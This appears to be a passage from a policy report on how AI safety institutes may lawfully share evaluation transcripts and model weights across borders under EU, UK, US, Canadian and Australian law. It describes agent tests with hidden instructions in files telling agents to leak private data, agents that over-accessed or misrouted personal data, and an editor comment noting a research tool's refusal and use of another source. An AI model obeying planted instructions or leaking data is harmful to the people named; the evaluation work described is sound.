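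Prompts, answers and judgements therefore crossed borders more often than access to models did. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, though the reports may leave out some of what participants did. Institutes in that position depend on transcripts from others. Adan and colleagues want participants to have direct access to models so that they are more independent. This could also reduce how much personal data crosses borders, since an institute that runs a test itself can keep the transcript in its own country.

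Institutes will probably face more pressure to share transcripts. After the network's meeting in San Diego in 2025, members agreed that others should be able to replicate an evaluation and that evaluators should check its quality, for example by analysing transcripts. They had not agreed on what information to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

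The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and covered personal data among other subjects. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leakage of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also lists Japan as a leader. In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and about half of the tasks concerned leakage.

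The leakage tasks put the agent in three kinds of situation. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed only by refusing outright. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send private data to an outsider. In the rest, nobody intended harm, but the agent could leak sensitive data by carrying out the request carelessly. For example, it might have to publish a batch of posts, one of which contained a password. It could pass by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do, but not by refusing the whole job.

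Across all languages, the agents passed only about 35% of the leakage tasks, much the same as for fraud. This figure is rough, because the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once and some failures came from faulty translation or technical errors. Annotators also disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance when deciding whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. If institutes differ over that in a test, they may also differ over what to remove from a real file.

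The data in the tests was mostly synthetic, as far as the published design shows. Seah and colleagues describe the tools as "entirely synthetic", meaning that a tool for sending email only simulated sending it. The tasks came from public benchmarks, apart from ten on fraud that Kenya wrote for the exercise. The names and bank details in the tasks were presumably invented too, but an institute would have to check each benchmark to be certain.

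The exercise did involve real people on the institutes' side. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes, whose staff labelled each one and commented on the difficult cases. The published report names 70 contributors, who presumably agreed to be named. A working spreadsheet showing how each of them judged each answer would reveal more about them. A copy sent to "the Australian institute" might also reach five organisations outside the department, including the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, because Australia drew on their researchers.

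*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic follow-up test by Singapore and South Korea. The two countries' institutes gave three agents 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. Each institute built its own version of the tasks, and another model played the user. Nobody attacked the agents. None of them completed every task both correctly and safely, and agents that finished a task often looked at information they did not need or sent it to the wrong person.

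Most of the tools ran on local servers with made-up data. But Slack, an office messaging service, was hard to imitate, so the researchers connected the agents to a real workspace whose users could see the messages. A transcript from that task could contain those users' names even if the researchers had invented everything else.

Baek and colleagues' scoring method is also useful for redaction. To find out whether an agent had leaked a password by email, they checked the command that sent the email, because the agent's closing message to the user might not mention the leak. Someone preparing a transcript for a partner should check the commands for the same reason. The researchers also left irrelevant files within the agents' reach, as an office would. If an agent working with real files opens more than it needs, its transcript will be full of personal data unrelated to the test, so the runs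 with the worst privacy failures will take longest to redact.

### Personal data inside model weights

A model can retain details from its training text and repeat them, even though nobody can look up a person in its weights as they would in a database. In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and one built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, could never qualify.

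The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training data is "insignificant", whether someone extracts it directly from the model or gets it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if a few people's details are easy to obtain. As with transcripts, the assessment covers all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

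The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant". It expects the developer to document who tested the model, how and with what results, including tests of whether the model repeats its training text. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the kinds of attack the test covered. Results from one model are also weak evidence about another, because the risk depends on the training data and how the developer used it in training. A partner should therefore ask for results on the exact version it will receive.

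Sending weights abroad can change whether they count as personal data. The EDPB distinguishes a model that only a company's employees can reach from one that is open to the public, and accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for each. A foreign institute falls between the two. Filters that stop a chatbot from repeating a home address may also not stop someone who holds the weights from extracting it.

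An AI safety institute is unusually able to extract personal data from a model's weights, because its staff bypass safeguards as part of their work and have the computing power to do it. By the reasoning in EDPS v SRB, weights that are anonymous for an ordinary company might be personal data for an institute. If they are, sending them to another country is a transfer and must meet the transfer rules. If the model stays where it is and the partner only sends it prompts, any personal data in the replies still leaves the country.

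The partner may also have to check whether the model was built lawfully. Where a model retains personal data and a different organisation deploys it, the EDPB expects that organisation to make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. The check covers where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The EDPB divides a model's life into development and deployment, and an outside institute's test before release does not clearly belong to either. An institute that asks for weights would still be prudent to make the check, which can be simple if the test poses little risk to anyone.

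### Thurnherr's three tiers

A published proposal already sorts what institutes should share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American institutes should give to the rest of the International Network, and arrived at three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"**, to share by default: evaluation and risk-management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute.
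- **The "Gray Area"**, to decide case by case: early research, forecasts, detailed testing methods and the results of evaluations once a model is out.
- **"High Trust" information**, to withhold from the network but perhaps share with a close ally: results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, weights, developers' private datasets and reports of cyberattacks on developers.

The tier depends on two criteria, neither of which concerns the people whose data is in the files. The first is whether the information might be commercially sensitive, because developers could stop trusting an institute that shared it. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

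An item's tier does not always reflect whether it contains personal data. Private datasets and weights are in the most restricted tier for commercial and security reasons, and they are also likely to contain personal data. But evaluation results for a released model are in the middle tier whether they consist of a page of averages or a thousand transcripts with names in them. Lessons about running an institute are in the open tier, although an honest account of why a project failed may describe the conduct of two or three recognisable employees.

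The exception for close allies also needs care, because trust in a partner's discretion is a good reason to show it a developer's secret, if the developer agrees, but does not make it lawful to disclose personal data. Thurnherr suggests splitting the categories more finely in future work. An institute could start by splitting evaluation results into scores and transcripts, and could add to her two questions a third, asking whether the recipient could identify anyone from the file.

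## Checking European Union and British law

Before sending abroad a transcript that contains a real person's details, an official must establish how the institute obtained the file, to whom it owes confidentiality, and whether the law allows the data to leave the country or bloc. The AI Office in Brussels has a statute covering each point. The British institute has no statute of its own, so its lawyers rely on the general powers of a government department.

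### What the AI Office can demand from developers

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 91, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up and any other information needed to assess its compliance, and the provider must answer. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

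The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may do so to check compliance when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can ask for access through an API (an interface for sending the model prompts automatically) or for the source code.

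These grounds do not include a foreign partner's interest, so the AI Office could not demand transcripts from a developer just because CAISSI wanted them. The distinction can be hard to draw, though, because a warning from CAISSI might itself be a good reason to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office would then have to state its own purpose and reasons in the request, which the developer could challenge.

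The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A scientist from a partner institute who met the Act's criteria could perhaps serve as one. She would see the transcripts as the Commission's expert, and giving them to her own institute would be a separate disclosure.

The AI Office will get some of its files from other sources, such as a joint exercise on a model that anyone can download. It does not need to use either article to obtain those files, but the transfer rules still apply to any personal data in them.

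### Confidentiality and the meaning of "regulator"

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep information confidential, but allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements. Recital 167, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists what the duty should protect in particular: intellectual property and trade secrets, the enforcement of the Act, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The list does not include people named in a file, who must rely on data-protection law.

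It is doubtful whether an AI safety institute counts as a foreign regulator. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI Office with the British institute and found that only the AI Office supervises the application of rules and investigates possible infringements. The British institute and CAISSI both work by voluntary agreement, so neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense.

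A court would have good reason to read the word narrowly. Developers give the AI Office their secrets under threat of fines, and a provision that lets those secrets leave the EU is an exception to the promise of confidence. There is also a case for a broader reading, because governments set up these institutes to do the technical work that an AI regulator would need, and a country without such a regulator may have no other body for the AI Office to talk to. But a cautious official should assume that the British institute and CAISSI fall outside the provision, whatever confidentiality agreement they sign. The separate regulator that a House of Commons committee has proposed for Britain would fit the word much better.

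The developer's agreement could solve part of the problem, since a company can usually release others from a duty to keep its secrets. But the developer cannot waive the confidentiality of an investigation or of another authority's classified material, and it cannot consent on behalf of the people named in a transcript.

A confidentiality arrangement would not settle the data-protection question either. The AI Act generally leaves the EU's data-protection laws unaffected under Article 2(7), which *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows with this year's amendments. These laws include Regulation 2018/1725, which binds EU institutions in place of the GDPR.

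### Four routes out of an EU institution

In a decision on model arrangements, the EDPS (2024) described a two-step test. The institution must first have a lawful basis for handling the data, and then a ground for transferring it. A lawful evaluation under Article 92 satisfies only the first step.

The easiest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission recognises that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Data can then go there without further safeguards. The Commission has adopted one for Britain, so the transfer rules would not normally stop the AI Office from sending a transcript to London, although the duty of confidence might.

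Without an adequacy decision, the institution has to provide appropriate safeguards. Better Regulation's *Article 48 Transfers subject to appropriate safeguards* reproduces the further condition that people must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Two public bodies can meet these requirements with a legally binding and enforceable instrument, such as a treaty with suitable terms. In a later decision, the EDPS (2025) confirmed that such an instrument needs no further authorisation from the supervisor.

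The alternative is an administrative arrangement, which need not be binding but needs the EDPS's approval. The guarantees it must contain are a matter for the drafters. To get approval for an arrangement built on the EDPS's model, the institution should also supply a transfer impact assessment, which examines the laws that will apply to the data abroad, including whether public authorities there are likely to ask for it. If those laws go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, the institution must add effective protections or not transfer the data.

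In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) authorised one of these arrangements between the European Medicines Agency and a Council of Europe body, for a programme that samples and tests medicines. The analogy is fairly close, since both partners are public bodies that need to share technical test results. The case number dates from 2024, which suggests that a request can take a long time. The model arrangement is also written for international organisations, so the AI Office would have to adapt it for a foreign government's laboratory.

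The last route is a narrow exception for transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. It might cover an urgent warning that an AI agent is attacking a named hospital administrator's account. The exception is a poor basis for a weekly exchange of transcripts, because the AI Office would have to show each time that the partner needed the personal details, and a redacted file would often be enough.

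An ordinary MoU does not meet the requirements of any of these routes on its own. Only the Commission can adopt an adequacy decision, and an MoU is not binding or enforceable. It could become an administrative arrangement if the parties added the safeguards and the EDPS approved it. Even with approval, the EDPS points out, a non-binding arrangement cannot create rights for the people whose data is transferred. Those rights must already exist in the rules that govern the recipient, and where they do not, the EDPS prefers a binding agreement.

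National institutes inside the EU face much the same choice under the GDPR. In its guidelines on transfers between public bodies, the EDPB accepts either a binding instrument or an administrative arrangement that the competent national authority has authorised. It also lets them use the GDPR's other transfer tools, such as standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved in advance. A foreign government department may be reluctant to sign clauses designed mainly for companies.

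### Schrems II and transfers to the United States

These rules are strict largely because of Schrems II, a July 2020 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook's transfers of his data from Ireland to the United States. The Court reasoned that the destination must protect the data to a standard essentially equivalent to EU law. American law did not, because it let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data beyond what was strictly necessary and gave those foreigners no effective remedy. The Court therefore struck down the adequacy decision for the United States. It upheld standard contractual clauses, but a contract between two companies does not bind a government, so anyone relying on such clauses must first check the destination's law, and add protections or stop the transfer if that law falls short.

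The reasoning applies even more directly to an institute than to a company. Facebook might be legally ordered to give data to an intelligence agency, but CAISSI is already part of the government and coordinates with the intelligence agencies. An impact assessment would therefore have to cover both the data CAISSI might choose to share and the data another agency could force it to hand over.

The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision in July 2023, based on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The framework relies on an American executive order that limits surveillance and on a new Data Protection Review Court that hears Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice.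 According to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026), a hearing was not expected before the end of 2026.

A second dispute concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency that polices companies' promises under the framework. In Trump v. Slaughter, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The privacy group noyb, founded by Schrems, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the FTC's loss of independence has major implications for transfers. The EDPB asked the European Commission in July to review the framework. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* on 19 November that officials on both sides thought the ruling did not threaten the framework. Louisa Klingvall of the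 European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and not government access to data.

The framework does not seem to cover public bodies, so its commercial side has limited relevance to an AI safety institute. More than 3,700 participants have joined by making public commitments that the FTC can enforce. CAISSI, which is part of a federal department, has made no such commitments. The AI Office could use the framework to send data to a certified American company, but it would need another route to send the same data to CAISSI.

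The surveillance safeguards would still count in an impact assessment for that other route, but they have weakened in one respect. Satish (2026) notes in *Third Time's the Charm* that removing three members in January 2025 left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum and disrupted its review of the complaints system. If Latombe wins his appeal on the ground that the review court lacks independence, the AI Office could hardly keep citing that court as an effective remedy.

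A mistake could also cost the Commission money. Satish explains that in January 2025, in Bindl v Commission, the General Court ordered it for the first time to compensate someone for an unlawful transfer. The claimant did not have to show a financial loss, because losing control of his personal data was enough. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, a person named in a transcript could try the same claim.

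### The British institute's legal basis

Parliament has not passed an act that creates the British institute or defines its functions, so the institute's powers are those of the department it belongs to. Under its common-law powers, a British department can do many things without specific statutory permission, including sharing information, provided that no statute, duty of confidence or human right prevents it. The institute has to rely on this general power as its legal gateway for sharing information.

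The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU regulation, separately requires a lawful basis for handling personal data. The most likely basis is Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest. Under section 8 of the Data Protection Act 2018, that includes processing necessary for a function of a government department. Testing AI models for dangers to the public is plausibly such a function. If a transcript reveals someone's health, religion or politics, the institute must also meet a stricter condition.

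This basis covers only processing that is "necessary". The institute may need to keep a name in a transcript for a week to work out why an agent sent an email to the wrong person, but a partner may not need the name to reproduce the test.

The common-law power is broad but easily displaced. Unlike a statute, a department's general power cannot override a duty of confidence, so a developer that gave the institute material in confidence can hold the institute to that duty.

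### The British transfer test since February 2026

Britain replaced its transfer rules on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. A transfer is still allowed only if the government has approved the destination by regulations, the parties have provided safeguards, or an exception applies. In the first two cases, protection abroad, taken as a whole, must now be "not materially lower" than in Britain.

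It is hard to tell how much this changes. The law firm Freshfields, writing before the test took effect, thought it unclear how the new wording differed from the older standard. "Not materially lower" sounds less strict than "essentially equivalent" because it allows somewhat lower protection. But under the Act, a minister considering whether to approve a country must take into account many of the issues that concerned the EU Court in Schrems II, including the rule of law, human rights and ways for people to obtain redress.

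The Act lets ministers approve transfers to a whole country, or limit approval to a particular recipient, kind of data or means of transfer. A minister who thought the test was met could therefore approve transfers of evaluation records to CAISSI alone. The regulations giving that approval would take effect unless Parliament objected. The minister may consider how desirable it is to make transfers easier, but the test must still be met.

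Britain's existing approval for the United States, known as the data bridge, extends the EU–US framework to British data. It covers only transfers to the same certified companies, so it also excludes CAISSI.

If the institute relies on safeguards, it has two main options. The first is for its department to sign a binding instrument with the partner. Each public body that signs must consider, "acting reasonably and proportionately", that the data protection test is met. What is reasonable depends partly on the nature and volume of the data, so ten transcripts with a few office email addresses need less investigation than a million users' conversations. The second is for the two sides to use a non-binding administrative arrangement, which needs authorisation from Britain's data-protection regulator.

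Under the amended rules, the partner can be either a public body or a person "exercising functions of a public nature". This helps with Singapore, whose institute is based at a university, because a British official does not first have to decide whether the university counts as part of the state.

Britain keeps an exception for transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest, and ministers may now specify by regulation when a transfer meets that description. They could, for example, specify warnings about AI systems that are attacking infrastructure. Parliament would have to approve such regulations, although in urgent cases they could take effect before it does. Ministers can also restrict, by regulation, transfers of a category of data to a country they have not approved.

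### National security and developers' contracts

Section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts personal data from many of the UK GDPR's provisions, including the transfer rules, where the exemption is required for national security or defence. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is required, but anyone it directly affects can challenge it before a tribunal.

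The exemption could apply to some of the British institute's work. If a test showed that a model could help someone attack the power grid, and the transcript named an engineer whose account the agent had entered, the government might have to warn the US government before any paperwork was ready. The exemption would be much harder to justify for a test in which an agent booked flights. Not every file at the institute is a national-security matter, even though its name includes "Security", and officials have to ask whether complying with the particular rule would cause harm.

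Even where the exemption applies, the institute needs a lawful basis for the disclosure. The exemption also does not release the institute from its promises to a developer.

Those promises are mostly unpublished. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by the department then responsible for the institute, mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not affect any binding agreements between the parties. It does not specify whether the institute may show OpenAI's material to a foreign government. A binding agreement may cover this, so an official would have to read it before replying to any request.

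Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the British institute and the AI Office keep evaluations separate when they depend on sensitive information or model access, and share tools and methods instead. This would protect developers' secrets and, incidentally, the privacy of many people in the transcripts. But neither body could check the other's most important results using the original records.

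If the institute may want to share transcripts, it should ask the developer for permission when it negotiates access to a model, because the developer is more likely to agree then than after a test with embarrassing results. The contract could name the partners that may see transcripts and require the developer to remove users' details before supplying any.

### A request from Washington

Suppose CAISSI asks both institutes for 40 transcripts from tests of the same unreleased model. The model acted as an agent with access to real websites and a real email account, and the transcripts name two testers, a shopkeeper, and several of her customers. CAISSI wants complete records to find out why its own test gave a different score.

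The AI Office holds its transcripts lawfully because it obtained them by evaluating the model under Article 92. Sharing them with CAISSI raises a confidentiality problem, because CAISSI is probably not a regulator for the purposes of Article 78. The developer might agree to the disclosure, which would resolve the problem for its trade secrets. But the transcripts would still contain the shopkeeper's details, and the EU–US framework would not cover sending those to CAISSI. Without a binding instrument or an approved arrangement, the AI Office could rely only on the public-interest exception. A discrepancy between two scores is unlikely to qualify, so the AI Office should refuse to send the complete files.

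The British institute can probably rely on its department's public functions to hold the transcripts. If its contract with the developer forbids disclosure to foreign governments, it needs the developer's consent to share them. The data bridge does not cover CAISSI. The 2024 partnership with the United States does not support the transfer either, unless its unpublished text contains binding safeguards, and the 2025 technology memorandum is expressly non-binding. The national-security exemption would be hard to justify for a shopkeeper's order book. The British institute should give the same answer as the AI Office.

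The British government could change its position sooner than the European Union. The department could negotiate a binding instrument with its American counterpart and reasonably judge for itself that protection would not be materially lower. A minister could also approve transfers to CAISSI by regulations. The AI Office can use a binding instrument without the EDPS's authorisation too, but the instrument would have to meet the stricter standard of essential equivalence. A non-binding arrangement would need the EDPS's authorisation.

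Meanwhile, both institutes could offer CAISSI an anonymised version. To explain a difference in scores, CAISSI needs the agent's commands, the order of the steps and the scoring decisions, but seldom the shopkeeper's name. Replacing names with codes may not be enough, because the ruling on coded data in EDPS v SRB concerned the duty to inform people, not transfers abroad. It would be safer to delete the key that links codes to names, rewrite any passages that a search engine could trace, and check that CAISSI could not identify the shopkeeper from what remains.

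<!-- Note for the editor: S7 is not used. The research tool refused the Article 78 page and said not to look for it under another address, and S7 is that article read elsewhere. Article 78 is described here only from the section brief and Recital 167, so its wording needs checking through a permitted source. The statements on the Data Protection Act 2018 (sections 8, 26 and 27), common-law powers, the UK–US data bridge, the EU adequacy decision for Britain and the facts of Schrems II rest on general knowledge, not on the supplied pages. -->

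## Checking the law of the United States and other partners

If the request for transcripts had gone from London to CAISSI instead, American privacy law would probably not have protected the shopkeeper. The United States has no general data-protection statute like the GDPR. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies, covers only some of their files and some of the people in them. A CAISSI official would face greater legal risk from the laws protecting developers' secrets, one of which carries a possible prison sentence.

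### Which files the American Privacy Act covers

The Act restricts the disclosure of any record in a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier, such as an employee number. Personnel files are a common example.

The test is how staff find a file in practice. In Henke v. Department of Commerce (1996), Wanda Henke wanted to see what reviewers had written about her company's proposals to a grant programme at NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST could have searched its files by name, but a federal appeals court held that this ability was not enough if staff did not use it.

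CAISSI's staff presumably file transcripts by model, test and date. If so, the Act's limits on disclosure do not apply to the shopkeeper's transcript, even if it contains her name. They might well apply to a log of which employees opened the transcript, if security staff look up entries by user name. The Act is therefore more likely to restrict the records a partner would inspect in an audit than the transcripts it would need to check a score. CAISSI could also bring transcripts under the Act if it filed them by user, for example by opening a file on each user it suspected of misusing a model.

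Even within a system of records, the Act protects only American citizens and foreigners with permanent residence. A British scientist on secondment to CAISSI would normally have no protection under it. Congress has extended some of the Act's court remedies to citizens of certain other countries, but only for records shared for law enforcement. Transcripts seldom show immigration status, so the safest course is to treat everyone in a file covered by the Act as protected.

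### When CAISSI may disclose without consent

An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose a protected record, even to another American agency, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. Most of the exceptions are of little use to a foreign institute. The law enforcement exception, for instance, covers only authorities under American control. An agency may disclose a record in an emergency affecting someone's health or safety, but must then send a notice to the last known address of the person the record is about. It may also share records for statistical research in a form that does not identify anyone.

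The most promising exception is for a "routine use", which is a disclosure whose purpose is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In Britt v. Naval Investigative Service (1989), an appeals court looked for "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes. A disclosure does not qualify just because the agency makes it regularly. If CAISSI keeps access logs to secure its systems, it could fairly argue that sending them to London for an audit of that security is compatible. The argument would be weaker if it sent them so that London could study how American testers work.

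The agency must also describe the routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow at least 30 days for comments. Agencies' notices often permit disclosure to foreign authorities that investigate or prosecute offences, but the British institute does neither. NIST might therefore have to add a use such as "disclosure to a foreign government body that tests AI models, where it needs the record to check an evaluation". A memorandum between the two institutes cannot replace the Federal Register notice.

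CAISSI would have to record the date, purpose and recipient of each disclosure and keep the entry for at least five years. Before sending a protected record outside the federal government, it would also have to make reasonable efforts to ensure the record was accurate and complete. This would be awkward for a file on someone an agent had wrongly accused, as may have happened in the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

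A British official sending files to CAISSI should also ask which office will hold them. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, where they would report to the heads of two offices. Courts have held that the president's immediate staff are not an "agency", so a file that reached them could fall outside the Privacy Act.

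### Trade secrets and cooperative research agreements

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information they learn at work, even to friendly governments, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An offender must be dismissed and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that the authorisation must come from a statute, or from a regulation that Congress gave the agency power to make, so an MoU is not enough. NIST's statute lets it cooperate with other governments on standards, but that is weak authority for disclosing a particular company's secrets. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the institute into law. An express power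 to share findings with named partners would fit well in such a bill. Until Congress grants that power, the developer's consent is the most practical solution.

A developer has additional protection if it works with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard agreement for joint research between a federal laboratory and a company. By statute, the laboratory is barred from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company through the project. The laboratory may choose to give similar protection to the project's results for up to five years.

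Under a CRADA, CAISSI would have to protect a developer's confidential technical documents but might have some discretion over transcripts that its own staff produced. That discretion would not cover anything in a transcript that revealed the developer's secrets, such as a hidden instruction built into the model.

NIST uses CRADAs for its AI Consortium, a research group that began with more than 280 organisations. When NIST widened the consortium's work in May 2026, it told existing members that they had to sign an amendment but did not have to reapply. It could add a term on foreign partners through a similar amendment.

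### CAISSI's agreements with developers

It is less clear whether CAISI's testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding that give the institute access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify their legal form, so a foreign partner would have to ask whether the CRADA statute applies.

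According to the announcement, the institute had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. A transcript from such a test may contain dangerous instructions that the public version would refuse to give, which is a reason to restrict the transcript even if it mentions no one.

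Evaluators from across the US government may take part in the tests, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. If CAISI classified a transcript from such a test, a British official would need both the developer's consent and an arrangement for exchanging classified material to read it.

NIST does not mention sharing with foreign institutes in its 2026 announcement, although in 2024 it named the British institute as a partner in giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements may still permit such sharing. But NIST says CAISI's tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so CAISI may be reluctant to give findings to a regulator such as the AI Office.

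The two institutes have exchanged results on an unreleased model at least once. Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports, from a company blog post, that the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and gave the results to its American counterpart under their partnership. Anthropic publicised the exchange, which suggests that it had no objection. The partnership therefore gave the American institute information about the model before it announced its own formal access agreement with Anthropic that August.

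In May 2026 Microsoft announced an agreement with the British institute similar to its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company with agreements in both countries could let the institutes compare results, or give both the same material so that neither government had to send it to the other.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models, along with information about their training and safety tests, before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill is still in committee. If it passed, the NSA would hold the most detailed records, and a foreign institute might have to ask an intelligence agency for records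 that developers now give CAISSI voluntarily.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give "countries of concern", or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies, for example, to genomic data on more than 100 people and to health or financial data on more than 10,000. It covers data even if they have been anonymised or encrypted.

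No member of the International Network is a country of concern, so the rule would not normally prevent an exchange between CAISSI and the institute in London. But if an American developer sells or licenses bulk sensitive data to a foreign buyer, even one in a friendly country, the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling it to a country of concern. In one of the rule's examples, selling access to a chatbot is also a covered transaction if the company knows the chatbot can reproduce the sensitive data it was trained on.

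The rule exempts official business conducted by the American government's employees, contractors and grantees, as well as transactions under an agreement with the government. CAISSI could therefore send details of an attack through the planned US–China incident channel without breaking this rule, however many people the details concerned. It would still have to comply with the Privacy Act and the Trade Secrets Act. A developer that gave the same data to a Chinese laboratory on its own initiative could not rely on the exemption.

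### Canada

Canada's Privacy Act covers personal information under a federal institution's control, regardless of how staff file it. Its limits on disclosure protect foreigners as well as Canadians. Section 8 forbids disclosure without consent except in listed cases. The exception for foreign governments, paragraph 8(2)(f), permits disclosure under an "agreement or arrangement" with a foreign state or one of its institutions, for the purpose of administering or enforcing a law or carrying out a lawful investigation.

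A non-binding MoU could probably count as an "arrangement", but the purpose requirement is harder to meet, because an institute that tests a model with the developer's agreement is not usually enforcing a law or investigating an offence. The Australia–Canada memorandum is an especially poor basis for using this paragraph, since the departments did not intend it to cover personal information.

Other paragraphs of section 8 allow disclosure without an international arrangement. An institution may disclose information for the purpose for which it obtained it, or for a consistent use. In Bernard v. Canada (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada looked for a connection between the original purpose and the new use that was direct enough for the person to reasonably expect that use. A developer's engineer who helps with a joint test can expect the partner institute to see her name, but the shopkeeper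 has no reason to expect this because nobody told her about the test.

Paragraph 8(2)(j), on research, is more promising for transcripts. The head of the institution must be satisfied that the research cannot reasonably succeed without information that identifies people. The recipient must also promise in writing not to disclose the information again in a form that could identify those people. The Canadian department could attach this promise to a non-binding memorandum, but would still have to explain why a redacted transcript was not enough.

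In an emergency, the head may disclose information if the public interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. The head must notify the Privacy Commissioner, beforehand if reasonably practicable. This power could cover a warning that an agent has taken over a particular person's account, but hardly a standing arrangement for exchanging transcripts.

Section 8 does not apply to publicly available information. If an agent copied a shopkeeper's telephone number from her public website, the Act would not prevent the department from sending it to Canberra, but it would still protect her private emails to a customer. An official therefore has to know where each detail in a transcript came from, which is another reason to keep the full record of the pages and accounts an agent opened. The Act also exempts much information about government employees' work from its limits on disclosure, so Canadian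 testers' names are easier to share than those of outsiders.

### Australia

An Australian department has to apply two of the Australian Privacy Principles, which are set out in the Privacy Act 1988 and protect people of any nationality. Principle 6 governs whether the department may disclose the information at all. If it collected the information for one purpose, it generally needs the person's consent to disclose it for another. It does not need consent if an Australian law authorises the disclosure, or if the person would reasonably expect the disclosure and the second purpose is related to the first (directly related, for sensitive information such as health details).

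When the recipient is overseas, Principle 8 also requires the department to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient does not breach the principles, and the department may be liable if the recipient does. The regulator's guidance generally expects an enforceable contract. A non-binding memorandum could contribute to those reasonable steps if it had detailed rules on security, use and deletion, but the Australia–Canada memorandum lacks them. Even with such rules, the department could be liable for a breach by the partner, and it could not enforce the memorandum.

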